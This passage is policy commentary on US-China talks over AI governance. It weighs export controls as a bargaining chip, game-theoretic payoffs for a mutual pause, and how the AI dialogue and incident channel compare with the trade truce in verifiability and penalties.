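Few people openly argue for trading access to chips for safety commitments, but there is a case for it. Chinese officials raised export controls in Geneva without prompting, and linkage in arms control worked best when the United States offered the Soviet Union something it clearly wanted. Washington could offer to postpone new controls rather than loosen existing ones. Trump did this without getting anything in return.

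The offer may be worth less than it seems. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. More chips would also make a Chinese promise harder to enforce. In Gan's example, a pause can't begin if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Postponing new controls would cause less of this problem than selling better chips.

Kimmel wants to leave export controls to economic channels and focus the AI dialogue on risks that threaten both countries. This is close to the parallel action Sheehan proposes. But the AI dialogue now takes place inside an economic channel, so leaving export controls there no longer separates the two subjects.

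Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for the dialogue. The seven former US officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other six, who work on AI safety or in unofficial talks, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the respondents through personal contacts, so the poll is more useful as a list of ideas than as a forecast.

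Xiao also wants cooperation to continue alongside competition, and asks that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks, so that the talks go better. The chip rule came 11 days before the planned AI dialogue. A short quiet period before each round would be easy to check and would require little of either government, though either could rush its measures out before the period began.

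**Offering nothing.** In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they regarded AI as a winner-take-all race. The administration has since agreed to talks, but Bessent still calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is behind by choice and wants Washington to enter talks with realistic expectations. The Los Angeles Times reports that in earlier negotiations Beijing said it was behind and won concessions. Other critics whom Kimmel quotes say that long negotiations suit Beijing because they delay changes to the status quo.

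These are good reasons not to reward China for attending meetings, but weaker reasons to refuse an exchange of incident reports, which gives away little and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants limits on China's AI development, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows, but still expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks.

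Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. According to Kimmel, Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who is less hostile but also sceptical, told The Straits Times that the summit would not change America's decision to compete (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

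The suspicion is reasonable for a country that is behind, because a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. In Gan's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each party because they share strategic control equally. If the follower expected only 30% of that control, restraint would be worth 1.78 to it. Deterring a breakout would then require a 65% chance of timely detection, up from 32%, and monitoring that good would cost the follower three times what it gained from the agreement.

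A common ceiling would be easier for China to accept than a freeze, since China could keep developing AI until it reached the same limit as the United States. But the response window would shrink as China caught up, and the United States would give up its lead. This is probably the hardest disagreement to settle, because the terms that make restraint fair to China also make it riskier for the United States.

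### How the arrangement scores

| Step | AI dialogue and incident channel | Trade truce |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | None stated, which suits an exchange of information | Clear for soybeans, vague for rare earths |
| Announcement | Poor: the accounts differ on military decisions | Fair: named measures, but no stated exchange between them |
| Evidence | Poor: no agreed duty to report incidents | Good for tariffs and purchases, weaker for licences and chip enforcement |
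| Penalty | None | Strong: either side can restore what it suspended |
| Way back | A date for the next round, but no plan for a breakdown | Renewal by the two leaders |

The AI talks can proceed despite low scores because neither government has yet promised restraint that the other could exploit. A promise to limit training would need all five steps, including verification methods that the two governments have barely begun to discuss. Borrowing the truce's penalties before then would be a mistake. For example, threatening tariffs over a late incident report would mainly discourage governments from admitting incidents.

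The governments could make two repairs now. They could publish one sentence, in both languages, stating which military decisions require a human and what the human must do. They could also move the incident contacts out of the trade mechanism and agree to keep them working for six months if either side suspends the dialogue.

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires. Trade, AI regulation and Taiwan are reportedly on the agenda. If the leaders extend the truce and the AI dialogue continues, outsiders will learn little about whether one depends on the other. They would learn more if the truce lapsed in January and one government still reported a later AI incident to the other.
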